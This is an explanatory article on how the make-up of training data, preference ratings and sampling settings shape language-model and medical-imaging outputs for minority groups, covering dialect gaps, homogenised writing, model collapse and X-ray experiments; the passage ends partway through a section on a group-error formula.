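# How the make-up of training data shapes what AI models produce for minority groups

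## How training data reaches a model's outputs

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers collect trillions of words, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its predictions fit those words well. The model's grammar and facts come from this process rather than being written by hand. What the model can do therefore depends heavily on dataset composition, which covers what the collection contains and in what proportions, who wrote it, and who judged it.

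Some groups supply far more training data than others. Speakers of minority dialects, disabled people and neurodivergent people (whose minds work differently from the majority's, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia) often supply little of it, or appear mainly in what other people write about them. Researchers who study dataset composition examine what models then produce for and about these groups. The same question applies to programs that recognise speech, read medical scans or draw pictures. Language models are a good starting point because many separate decisions affect how their data shapes their outputs.

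### Following one document

Suppose an autistic man writes a post on his personal blog about looking for work. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders couldn't find out what happened to the post. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does publish its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the model of that name.

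An online post first has to be collected by Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that most developers use. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that this archive is not a random sample of the internet. Its crawler started from a crowdsourced list of addresses in 2008, and the pages it collects skew towards wikis, news sites and blogs, and heavily towards English. The web itself is also skewed because a small group of active users writes most of it, and those users come disproportionately from rich Western countries.

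The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. They used simple rules to remove blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages with no English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion.

Next the blog post goes through a quality filter, a program that scores documents to decide which ones stay. The team trained this filter on examples of good and bad text. The good examples were mostly conversations with chatbots, along with explanations from a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. The bad examples were general web text. A post that resembles a helpful explanation therefore scores well, while a personal account may not. Ziems and colleagues cite evidence that filters built on other examples, including Wikipedia, favour text from wealthy,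 educated, urban areas. That finding may not apply to Olmo's filter, but it shows that a definition of quality can favour some groups' writing over others'.

The team also sorted the pages into 24 topics. To set the proportions, it trained many small models on different mixtures and calculated which mixture would do best on a set of benchmark tests. This greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the team then included high-scoring pages several times and removed low-scoring ones. In its illustration, the top 5% appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. The final mix held 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number. The team's choices about what a good page looks like and which tests matter determined what happened to the blog post, although nobody made a decision about autistic people.

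If the post survives, the model trains on it. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. In symbols, it minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it),

an average over all n tokens in the training set. A pattern found in 2% of the text therefore contributes roughly 2% of the sum. If people in some situation write one phrase 90 times in 100 and another phrase 10 times, the best possible prediction is 90% and 10%, so a perfect model would keep the rarer phrase at its true frequency. Real models fall short of that, and they have least to go on where examples are few.

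After this stage, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on sample questions with good answers. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons step by step, the team chose about 2.3 million such examples. Other developers' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated the answers. Those models and their developers therefore largely determine how long, warm or direct an answer should be.

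### Following one rating

The next stage of training uses human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can't write an exact formula for what people want from an answer, so they use recorded choices between answers instead. Suppose a rater reads the question "How do I ask my manager for a quieter desk?" and two replies. Reply A opens with sympathy and suggests raising the matter over coffee. Reply B is a two-line email, ready to send. The rater picks B, and developers add that choice to the preference data.

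Developers use that store to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard form:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, the prediction is that each is equally likely to be chosen. A larger difference in scores means a more confident prediction that the higher-scoring answer will be chosen. Once the scores fit the recorded choices, developers train the language model further to produce high-scoring answers.

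Raters have little power, because a client or project manager usually decides which values the ratings should serve. Someone also decides whom to recruit. Ziems and colleagues report that 28 in-house annotators supplied the judgements for one well-known dataset from Peking University. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had over 13,000 contributors, but 89.1% of its annotators identified as male.

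Sometimes no person rates the answers. For Olmo 3 Think, the team paired an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and counted the strong model's answer as preferred. In a later round, another model scored open-ended chat from 0 to 1. Human taste still influences these scores through the scoring model's training and the instructions the team wrote for it.

After a model's release, a company builds it into a product, often with standing instructions that users never see. Users can then steer how the model applies what it has learned through the questions they type, but they have almost no say in its training data.

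### How a group can fare badly

A group may be absent from the data. When Olmo's language filter drops pages with no English, it removes a village newsletter in Welsh, along with any letters from its readers.

A group may also appear in the data, but too rarely. Most knitting tutorials, for example, are written for right-handed knitters. A model trained on only a few left-handed tutorials may begin a left-handed pattern correctly but slip back into right-handed instructions by the third row. Absence and rarity are both forms of underrepresentation, in which the group supplies too little of the data for the model to learn its patterns well.

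Misrepresentation is a separate problem, and it can affect even a group that the data mentions constantly. For example, sighted relatives, doctors and charities all write about blind people. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) observe that web text rarely records its author, so a model tends to link a phrase like "a blind person" to text about blind people, much of it written by outsiders. When they asked GPT-4 in 2023 for a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, the answer dwelt on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border, which reads like a sighted person's guess at what blindness is like.

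Finally, a group can supply its judgements and be outvoted. Suppose nine raters in ten prefer the sympathetic reply about the desk (A) and the tenth prefers the email (B). If the developers pool the ratings, the reward model fits best when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.9, which makes r_A − r_B = ln 9, or about 2.2. Reply A now scores higher for everybody, because the formula has no term for who is asking. A model trained purely to maximise the score will give reply A practically every time, although only nine raters in ten preferred it. Training on pooled ratings can therefore push a 10% habit towards zero, even though learning to predict text can preserve it at 10%. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes the general result as uniform behaviour that fails to distinguish between users. Some developers soften the effect with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, though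 Ettinger and colleagues left that penalty out of their reinforcement learning.

These problems have different remedies. Adding more text helps with rarity, but it does little about misrepresentation if the same outsiders write the new text, and it doesn't change how votes are counted.

The faults in a model's outputs don't correspond one-to-one with the faults in its training data. There may be a performance gap, where members of a group get more errors or less useful help than other users. The model may give a distorted picture of the group, for instance by making every autistic character in its stories a mathematical prodigy. It may also leave the group out. Dhingra notes that models tend to default to the majority when a request doesn't specify identity, and a group's opinions or way of writing can be left out in the same way. Each fault needs its own measurement. Comparing error rates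 on matched questions reveals a performance gap but can miss an omission, because a model could understand a dialect perfectly and answer its speakers as accurately as other users, yet never write in that dialect.

### What "representative" data would be

The usual advice is to make training data representative, a word with several meanings. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how it came to cover, among other things, a sample that matches the population's proportions, a sample with equal numbers from each group, and a sample with enough people from every group.

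The table shows a hypothetical case in which a group makes up 2% of the population and a developer can afford 1,000 voice recordings. "Enough" means at least 100 examples per group, the minimum that *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) uses as an illustration.

| Meaning of "representative" | Recordings from the group | Recordings from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the population | 20 | 980 |
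| Equal across groups | 500 | 500 |
| Enough for each group | at least 100 | at most 900 |

No dataset satisfies all of these. The group's share of the training set ranges from 2% to 50%.

Proportional data suits an opinion poll, which estimates something about the whole population, better than it suits a model that has to work for each person. Chasalow and Levy point out that a small group may get worse performance even when the sample is proportional. This can happen because training minimizes the average loss, which barely rises when a model does badly on 2% of its examples. Using equal numbers from each group avoids this problem but is harder to do. In a set of 1,000 recordings with only 20 from the smaller of two groups, the developer must find 480 more from a small population, or repeat the same 20 many times, and discard nearly half of the others.

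*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) notes that people who talk about fairness often have the idea of "enough" in mind. This idea sets a minimum count and ignores proportions, so a proportional sample of 100,000 recordings, with 2,000 from the group, would easily meet it. But nobody knows the right count beforehand, and a hundred recordings from two families would meet the threshold while missing most of the group's variety. Developers have to test how well the model works for the group, and researchers have fitted formulas to how errors fall as a group's share of the data grows. A law that requires "representative" data without defining the word allows all of these readings.

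### When the data is the cause

The linguist Jack Grieve says in the University of Birmingham's *Understanding bias and discrimination in AI* that racist and sexist outputs can generally be traced to the training data. This broad claim is hard to dispute, since a model has few other sources of stereotypes. But it doesn't establish that any particular gap comes from any particular feature of the data, such as a group's small share of it.

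In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models from four families, including GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in Standard American English, the variety that US schools and institutions favour, and in African American Language, a rule-governed variety that many African Americans use. Every family did worse on the African American Language versions. The cause remains uncertain, since the gap could come from too little African American Language in the training text, later tuning, awkward wording in the rewritten questions, or the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, which breaks African American Language into slightly more pieces.

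Yang tested the last of these by making nine models read both versions character by character, with everything else held constant. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way models split words at the moment of use doesn't account for it. Yang trained no models and altered no training data, so the small share of African American Language in that data remains a plausible cause.

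Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied both correlations and controlled changes to the data. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and recorded how often a model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability, with 50% meaning no preference. In the correlational part, models favoured a stereotype more strongly when the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. The link appeared early in training. This is consistent with the data causing the bias, but a correlation can't show what would happen if somebody changed the data.

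Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training data, and the results were mixed. As one collection of web text replaced another in 25% steps, the overall score on one of their two tests went from 60.97% to 61.82%, 61.40%, 63.49% and 61.92%. Removing Reddit moved gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions between the two tests.

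Chance accounts for some of this. The researchers also examined ten smaller models trained on the same data but with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting values and other random choices in training. Overall scores on the test with the quarter steps had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, about as large as some of the steps. On the other test, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spread over 19.44 points. Two models trained with different amounts of a group's data could therefore easily differ by chance, so convincing evidence requires several training runs with each amount.

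Few people have the information needed to link a model's outputs to the make-up of its training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases of models that anyone can download. Only two releases met their standard for reporting the languages in the training text, and only three met it for reporting subject areas. Even when the text is public, its authors are seldom recorded, so researchers have to estimate what share came from autistic or blind writers, for example.

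## The argument that a narrow norm marginalises minority ways of thinking

A model can make equally few mistakes for every group and still treat one group's way of speaking, thinking or judging as the norm. Several researchers argue that language models do this with cognitive style, a person's habitual way of taking in information, reasoning and communicating. These styles differ between cultures as well as between individuals. For example, Menominee children in the United States often grouped animals by shared habitat or dependence on each other, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) use this finding in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* to illustrate the variety that a single dominant style could displace.

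Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Training data over-represents a dominant way of thinking and writing.
2. Training pulls a model's outputs towards the commonest pattern in the data.
3. The outputs therefore fit minority users worse, or press them to conform.
4. Mass use spreads the norm among people and feeds it back into new training data.
5. This harms or wrongs the people outside the norm.

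Sourati and colleagues defend most of the steps in this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, Jutta Treviranus (2024), who directs a research centre on inclusive design in Toronto, concentrates on how statistical methods affect disabled people and others far from the average. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) ask whose behaviour developers copy when they make a chatbot or robot seem human. The evidence is much better for some of the argument's premises than for others.

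### Whose thinking is in the data

The first premise is well supported for language and culture, because web text is heavily skewed towards English and rich Western countries. There is much less evidence for it on cognitive style, because web pages hardly ever record how the writer's mind works.

The argument's premise is that minority ways of thinking make up a small share of the training data. One objection is that a corpus of trillions of words already contains almost every viewpoint. That is probably true, and it explains why a model can often produce an unusual view on request, but a viewpoint can be present and still be rare. A way of writing might appear in only one document in 10,000, and a quality filter that selects for tidy explanations may make it rarer still.

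Another objection is that neurodivergent people may have written a good deal of the web. In the preface to the dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) gives the personal example of a neurodivergent computer scientist who connects with the world through writing, and whose prose is all over the internet and so has probably ended up in training data. We can't infer from one writer how much of the web neurodivergent people wrote. If their share is large, the claim that they are underrepresented would be wrong, although outsiders might still supply most of the text *about* them.

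It is also unclear what such a share would measure. An autistic novelist and an autistic engineer may write very differently, and many blunt, literal writers aren't autistic. Treviranus makes a related point, that disabled people differ from each other as well as from the average. Researchers can identify a dialect by its grammar, but a cognitive style has no comparable markers. It may make more sense to ask how a model handles a particular habit, such as very direct wording, than what percentage of the data comes from people with a given cognitive style.

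Developers can also build in a norm without drawing it from the data. Rizvi and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 16 American researchers, designers and engineers who work on human-like AI. Nearly all had overlooked how their systems might shape users' and other developers' ideas about how people should communicate. Some assumed that neurotypical behaviour is what distinguishes a human from a bot. Rizvi and colleagues call this attitude neuronormativity, the treatment of neurotypical social behaviour as the standard. They trace the problem to Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's, because the test doesn't specify which people set the standard. Sixteen interviews show that some developers hold these assumptions, but not how common the assumptions are or how strongly they affect what a chatbot writes.

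### Why a rare style becomes rarer

Sourati and colleagues attribute the pull towards the most common pattern partly to the training objective itself, which they say "favors high-probability continuations, smoothing over outliers". This overstates what the objective does. Under the loss formula, if 5% of people answer a question bluntly and 95% soften the answer, a perfect predictor will still be blunt 5% of the time. If bluntness is rarer in the outputs than in the data, the objective alone doesn't explain it.

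One possibility is the way developers generate text from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts those probabilities before the software picks an option:

adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Squaring turns the blunt answer's 0.05 into 0.0025 and the cushioned answer's 0.95 into 0.9025. After rescaling, the blunt answer's probability is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.9025), or about 0.28%. Its odds have gone from 1:19 to 1:361.

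| Temperature | How often the 5% style appears |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% |
| 0 (always take the likeliest option) | 0% |

These figures are for a single choice between two options. A real answer involves a choice at every token, and early choices affect later ones, so the figure for a whole answer could be quite different. The effect also depends on how the other 95% is divided. If it consisted of 19 equally common styles, all twenty styles would have a 5% share, and a temperature of 0.5 would not change that. A rare style's share falls most when a single style makes up the rest, which is the situation the first premise describes. *ForTIFAI* (2025) makes the general point that even if a model represented its data perfectly, its text would over-represent the most common patterns whenever the method of generation favours likely sequences.

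Raising the temperature can add variety, but it makes every unlikely option more probable, including errors and nonsense. Sourati and colleagues also cite experiments in which adjusting the temperature was not enough to restore the variety that models had lost.

Tuning on human preferences also tends to narrow what a model produces, since a model that maximises a pooled score can drop a minority's favourite answer altogether. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He that helps separate the effect of tuning from that of text prediction. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model that had only learned to predict text, or with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. Dhingra notes that essays by different people were less varied with the tuned model than with the base model. If text prediction alone caused the narrowing,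 the base model should have narrowed the essays just as much.

Treviranus reaches a similar conclusion from data on people's needs. Even with "full and fair proportional representation" of disabled people in the data, Treviranus writes, the machine "will still side with the statistically average". Treviranus bases this on a plot of answers, collected over decades, to the question of what people need in order to thrive and participate fully. According to University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, about 80% of the needs cluster in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% are scattered across the outer 80%, where disabled people's needs tend to lie. The centre is therefore about 16 times as dense as the edge. A model that has to guess what someone near the edge needs has few similar people to learn from, even if the sample is fair.

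Treviranus goes further and holds that any statistical finding is accurate for the average person and wrong for people far from the average. This is too sweeping for a language model, which makes a new prediction for each prompt rather than applying one average to everybody. A user who explains an unusual need may well get a suitable answer. The plot also records what people said they need and doesn't test any AI system. Still, the argument about sparse data is sound, and it is strongest for people whose needs are unlike anyone else's.

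The second premise therefore holds for models as companies tune and run them, but not for text prediction itself. This affects the choice of remedy. Grimmett, writing for the University of Southern California, reports that Sourati's team wants developers to put more real-world diversity into training sets. More examples of a rare style would help a model learn it, but if developers then tune the model on pooled ratings and run it at a low temperature, users may rarely see that style.

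### Poor fit and pressure to conform

The best direct evidence for the third premise concerns nationality. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in only one country. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

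Indian participants accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw in each task (25%, compared with 19% for Americans). They also had to alter suggestions in slightly more of their tasks (63.5%, compared with 59.4%). Both groups finished faster with AI, but Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. The researchers acknowledge that some of this modest performance gap may come from participants relying on suggestions more than was helpful.

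The evidence of conformity is stronger. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. Its accuracy was 90.6% for essays written without AI and 83.5% for essays written with it. On the emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. Average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. AI moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than it moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing.

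AI didn't significantly reduce the Indian writers' errors, so corrected grammar doesn't explain this. The essays written with AI also lost detail. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another, using AI, wrote about family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. In testing for similarity, the researchers treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although the same 118 people wrote all the essays. Some of the most striking details also rest on very few cases. For example, three Indian participants chose sushi with AI, and none did without it. The shift towards American style is believable, but its size is uncertain.

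Direct tests with autistic users and autistic language are needed to show whether cognitive style follows the same pattern as nationality here. Treviranus and Rizvi offer something closer to testimony. Treviranus imagines a teenager with learning differences who wants to fit in and finds that ChatGPT can make anyone sound "normal", and asks what will happen to classmates' comfort with difference. Rizvi describes deliberately using simpler language to sound more "human" to readers and to programs that claim to detect AI writing.

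However, a user may want to fit in. Olusunle, in *How neurodivergent minds could humanize AI governance*, complains that most AI frameworks reflect neurotypical assumptions, but also points out that many neurodivergent people rely on AI tools to organise their thoughts and communicate clearly. Someone who uses a chatbot to soften a blunt email, for example, is conforming to the norm but may be glad of the help.

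### How the norm spreads among writers

The fourth premise depends on very large numbers of people using models that nudge them all in the same direction, because a writing assistant that nudges one person has little effect on a culture.

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, a chatbot (GPT-4o mini) to use however they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly, including 12 who refused to let it generate any text. The others relied on it heavily, and their essays clustered in meaning, away from all those written without a chatbot. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just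 as satisfied with them.

A weakness of this comparison is that people were given a chatbot at random but chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money might both rely heavily on the chatbot and write a neutral essay.

The team's other experiment avoids the difficulty by using the same drafts throughout. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the original drafts and the comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' own revisions were small and moved the essays in many directions, while all three models made larger changes in much the same direction. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which removed much of the first-person voice. Even when asked to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31%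 to 56%.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises two other experiments that found the same group effect alongside benefits for individuals. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people using a language model felt more productive, but their ideas converged as a group. Because of these individual benefits, no single writer has a reason to stop using the model.

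The pattern is similar outside the laboratory, but its cause is harder to identify. Sourati and another team analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looks for traces of researchers' native languages in the abstracts of their papers. The traces are fainter in abstracts written after language models arrived, and they fade further when a model rewrites the text. The rewriting result is an upper bound on the effect in practice, since few researchers have a model rewrite every sentence.

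Users can ask for a different style. The light users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment kept their own voices, and the model in the Indian study switched to Indian suggestions once the text supplied an Indian context. But an autocomplete tool has nowhere to type instructions, and people have to notice a default before they can object to it. Asking for variety may also have little effect. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that collections of AI-written texts add new content more slowly than collections of human ones, even when researchers change the prompts or settings to encourage variety. Users whose style isn't the default also have to describe it repeatedly, which other users don't have to do.

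There is less evidence that AI changes how people *think* than that it changes how they write. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote with a model deliberately set up to favour one side of an issue. In a survey afterwards, the writers' own answers leaned the same way. An assistant can therefore shift someone's opinion, at least briefly, but that is a much smaller change than altering how they reason. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects as an open question because researchers haven't followed users for long enough.

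### When models learn from models

The norm can also spread from one model to another without people adopting it. Developers already train models on text that other models wrote, as the Olmo team did with its sample answers, and web crawls now collect AI-written pages along with human-written ones.

Suppose one document in 1,000 is in a rare style, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them is in the rare style is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor has no examples of the style to learn from and can't pass it on. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if every generation learns only from the one before, a single pattern eventually takes over, and each pattern's chance of being the survivor equals its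 original share. A style that starts at 5% of documents therefore has a 95% chance of vanishing, even though nothing in the process is biased against it.

Chance alone eliminates a minority style slowly. With 1,000 documents per generation, a style that starts at 5% would coexist with a single rival for about 400 generations on average, and for far longer with the billions of documents in real training sets. Sampling at a low temperature eliminates the style much faster. At T = 0.5, odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 361 in the first model's output and 1 to 130,321 in the second's.

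Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from those articles, and used the continuations to train the next generation, up to the ninth. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely sequences and so pushed the output towards common patterns, in addition to any effect of chance. Later generations produced more and more of the sequences to which the original model assigned the highest probability, but they also introduced strange errors. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round of training, performance fell only slightly.

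Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, think news coverage was wrong to treat this kind of result as a forecast of ruin for AI. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of "model collapse", ranging from a catastrophic rise in error to the disappearance of rare data. Many well-known results assume that developers throw away all their old data after each round, which AI companies don't do. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even in the 2023 version of the OPT experiment, the error levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several further studies in which keeping old data alongside the new prevented complete collapse.

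This answers the prediction of ruin better than it answers the worry about minorities. Suppose original human text makes up a tenth of every new training set. A style with 5% of the original text can then never fall below 0.5% of the training set, but it could shrink to a tenth of its former share with little effect on average error. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accept that there are "very real threats" to rare data and that losing it could harm marginalised groups most. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* also cites work in which feedback loops disproportionately cut the representation of minority groups. The fourth premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Models are quite likely to lose some of what was rare to begin with unless developers take care to keep it, though they are unlikely to forget everything but the norm.

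### Who is harmed, and who is wronged

This is bad only if variety matters or somebody has a legitimate complaint. Sourati and colleagues mostly argue that variety matters. They say groups whose members think differently are better at solving problems and adapting, so a society that reasons in one style loses something even if the style is a good one. That loss would harm everyone, but it doesn't show that people outside the norm suffer a particular injustice.

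Treviranus describes current AI as a seductive form of "digital eugenics" that eliminates difference. The phrase is hard to defend, because many disabled people choose to use these tools, and Treviranus also calls them life changing when they turn speech, sound or images into accessible forms. A narrower complaint about risk assessment is more convincing. If an assessor adds up benefits and harms across all users, a product that serves 98% of people well and 2% badly will pass easily. When the same 2% lose out in hiring, education and healthcare, they can fairly object that every assessor treated their losses as negligible.

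But a shared norm is also useful, because strangers understand each other more easily when they write in similar ways. Sourati and colleagues grant that AI can make communication more efficient and more positive in tone. Dhingra adds that the value of uniform output depends on the task. Someone who asks a chatbot about severe chronic pain should get the same safe dosages as everyone else, but a wide range of possible treatments. People can argue for diversity in reasoning and expression while still wanting AI to give everyone the same facts.

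Even if a norm is useful, it's not clear who should adapt to it. Rizvi and colleagues draw on the double empathy problem, the theory that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, rather than one side having a defect. They cite research in which autistic people had high rapport with one another. If the theory is right, a chatbot that rewrites only the autistic person's messages leaves all the adapting to that person, when it could just as well explain a blunt message to the colleague who received it. But the autistic person may still prefer the rewriting. In the dissertation's preface, Rizvi resents having to prove that the text is human, but is also partly relieved that writing tools everyone can use might finally help people like the author fit in.

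## Medical images and other tests that change a group's share of the data

Researchers outside AI companies can use medical images to test how a group's share of the training data affects a model's errors. Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of X-rays, many labeled with the patient's sex and age, and a university team can afford to train an X-ray model dozens of times. The team builds training sets of equal size that differ in one group's share, trains models on each, and measures each group's errors on the same test patients. Outside researchers can't run this kind of experiment on a commercial chatbot, for example by retraining it on more text by autistic writers.

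Keeping the training sets the same size matters because a larger set usually improves accuracy for everyone. If a hospital added 10,000 images of women and its model became more accurate for women, the improvement could have come from the images showing women or just from the larger training set. But with a fixed size, each added image of a woman replaces an image of a man, so these experiments measure the combined effect of adding one and removing the other.

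### Chest X-rays of men and women

An influential early experiment, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020), used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases. X-rays of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The researchers kept the number of cases of each disease the same for both sexes, so unequal disease rates couldn't explain the results, and they repeated the experiment with 20 random selections of images.

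They evaluated the models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women did, and vice versa. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, the models' average AUC for that sex across the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Raising that sex's share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. Larrazabal and colleagues saw the same tendency in CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, and with three neural network designs. They urged the agencies that approve medical software to make explicit recommendations on gender balance.

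Some patients in these collections had a single X-ray and one had 184, so a few people could dominate the training. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used one image per patient and trained separate models for each disease on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women. In most combinations of disease and collection, the models did not always do better on the majority sex, which they should have done if a group's share were the only cause of the gap. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models trained on the NIH data did better on men even when every training image showed a woman, and those trained on CheXpert did better on women at every share.

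Weng and colleagues found that the share of each sex in the training data did affect results for both, strongly for some diseases. But a group can benefit from a larger share and still do worse than other groups, because something else is lowering its results.

Breast tissue can obscure the lungs, so the researchers tested whether it caused the gap by cutting off the lower two fifths of every image, for both sexes. The gap remained. A biological cause should also produce the same gap in both collections, but the gap for pneumothorax reversed. Large gaps appeared only when the researchers tested on NIH images, whichever collection they had used for training. The NIH test data is therefore part of the problem, possibly because of its labels, which software extracted from written reports and often got wrong. If test labels are wrong more often for women, a model will look worse for women regardless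 of what it learned.

### Kidneys, hearts and brains

For some organs, models trained on women have done worse on women than models trained on men. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models on CT scans of only men or only women to outline the kidneys, liver and pancreas, then measured how well each outline overlapped with the reference outline. In the AMOS collection, the model trained on men outlined women's left kidneys about 1% better than the model trained on women did. In the TotalSegmentator collection, the results for men's kidneys fell by about 6% when the training set contained no men.

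Across the two collections, both sexes and all four organs, training on men's scans gave the higher average overlap in 15 of 16 comparisons, though several of the differences were tiny. A second measure, the distance between the model's outline and the true one, gave more mixed results. Still, men's scans seem to have been better training data in these collections for patients of either sex.

Čevora and colleagues suggest that this is because the men's organs varied more. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 mL among men and 69 mL among women, so the training data for a model trained on men included a wider range of kidney sizes. This explanation is a hypothesis based on a correlation, and the experiment compared only 0% with 100%, so it doesn't show how a model trained on a mixed set would perform. The hypothesis is still a reason to ask how varied a group's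 examples are, as well as how many there are.

In *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) trained models to outline parts of the heart on MRI scans, varying the balance of sexes or races in the training data. They found significant bias in both experiments that varied race, but no significant bias when they varied sex.

The effect of a group's share of the data also depends on the type of model. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022) describes tests on brain scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The share of women in the training data had no significant effect on logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted measurements. It had more effect on a neural network. On the harder task of predicting which patients with mild cognitive impairment would get worse, the network's accuracy unexpectedly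 rose for men as well as women as the share of women increased.

### A formula for one group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that can accommodate many of these results:

group error = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ.

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate by training models on datasets of different sizes and compositions.

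The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. σ² sets its size, and p sets how quickly it shrinks. Doubling the group's examples halves this term if p is 1 and cuts it by 29% if p is 0.5.

The second term shrinks as the total number of examples grows, whichever group they come from. An X-ray model has to learn what ribs look like, for instance, and it can learn that from images of either sex. τ² and q play the same roles here as σ² and p in the first term. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, perhaps because some images are too blurred for anyone to read.

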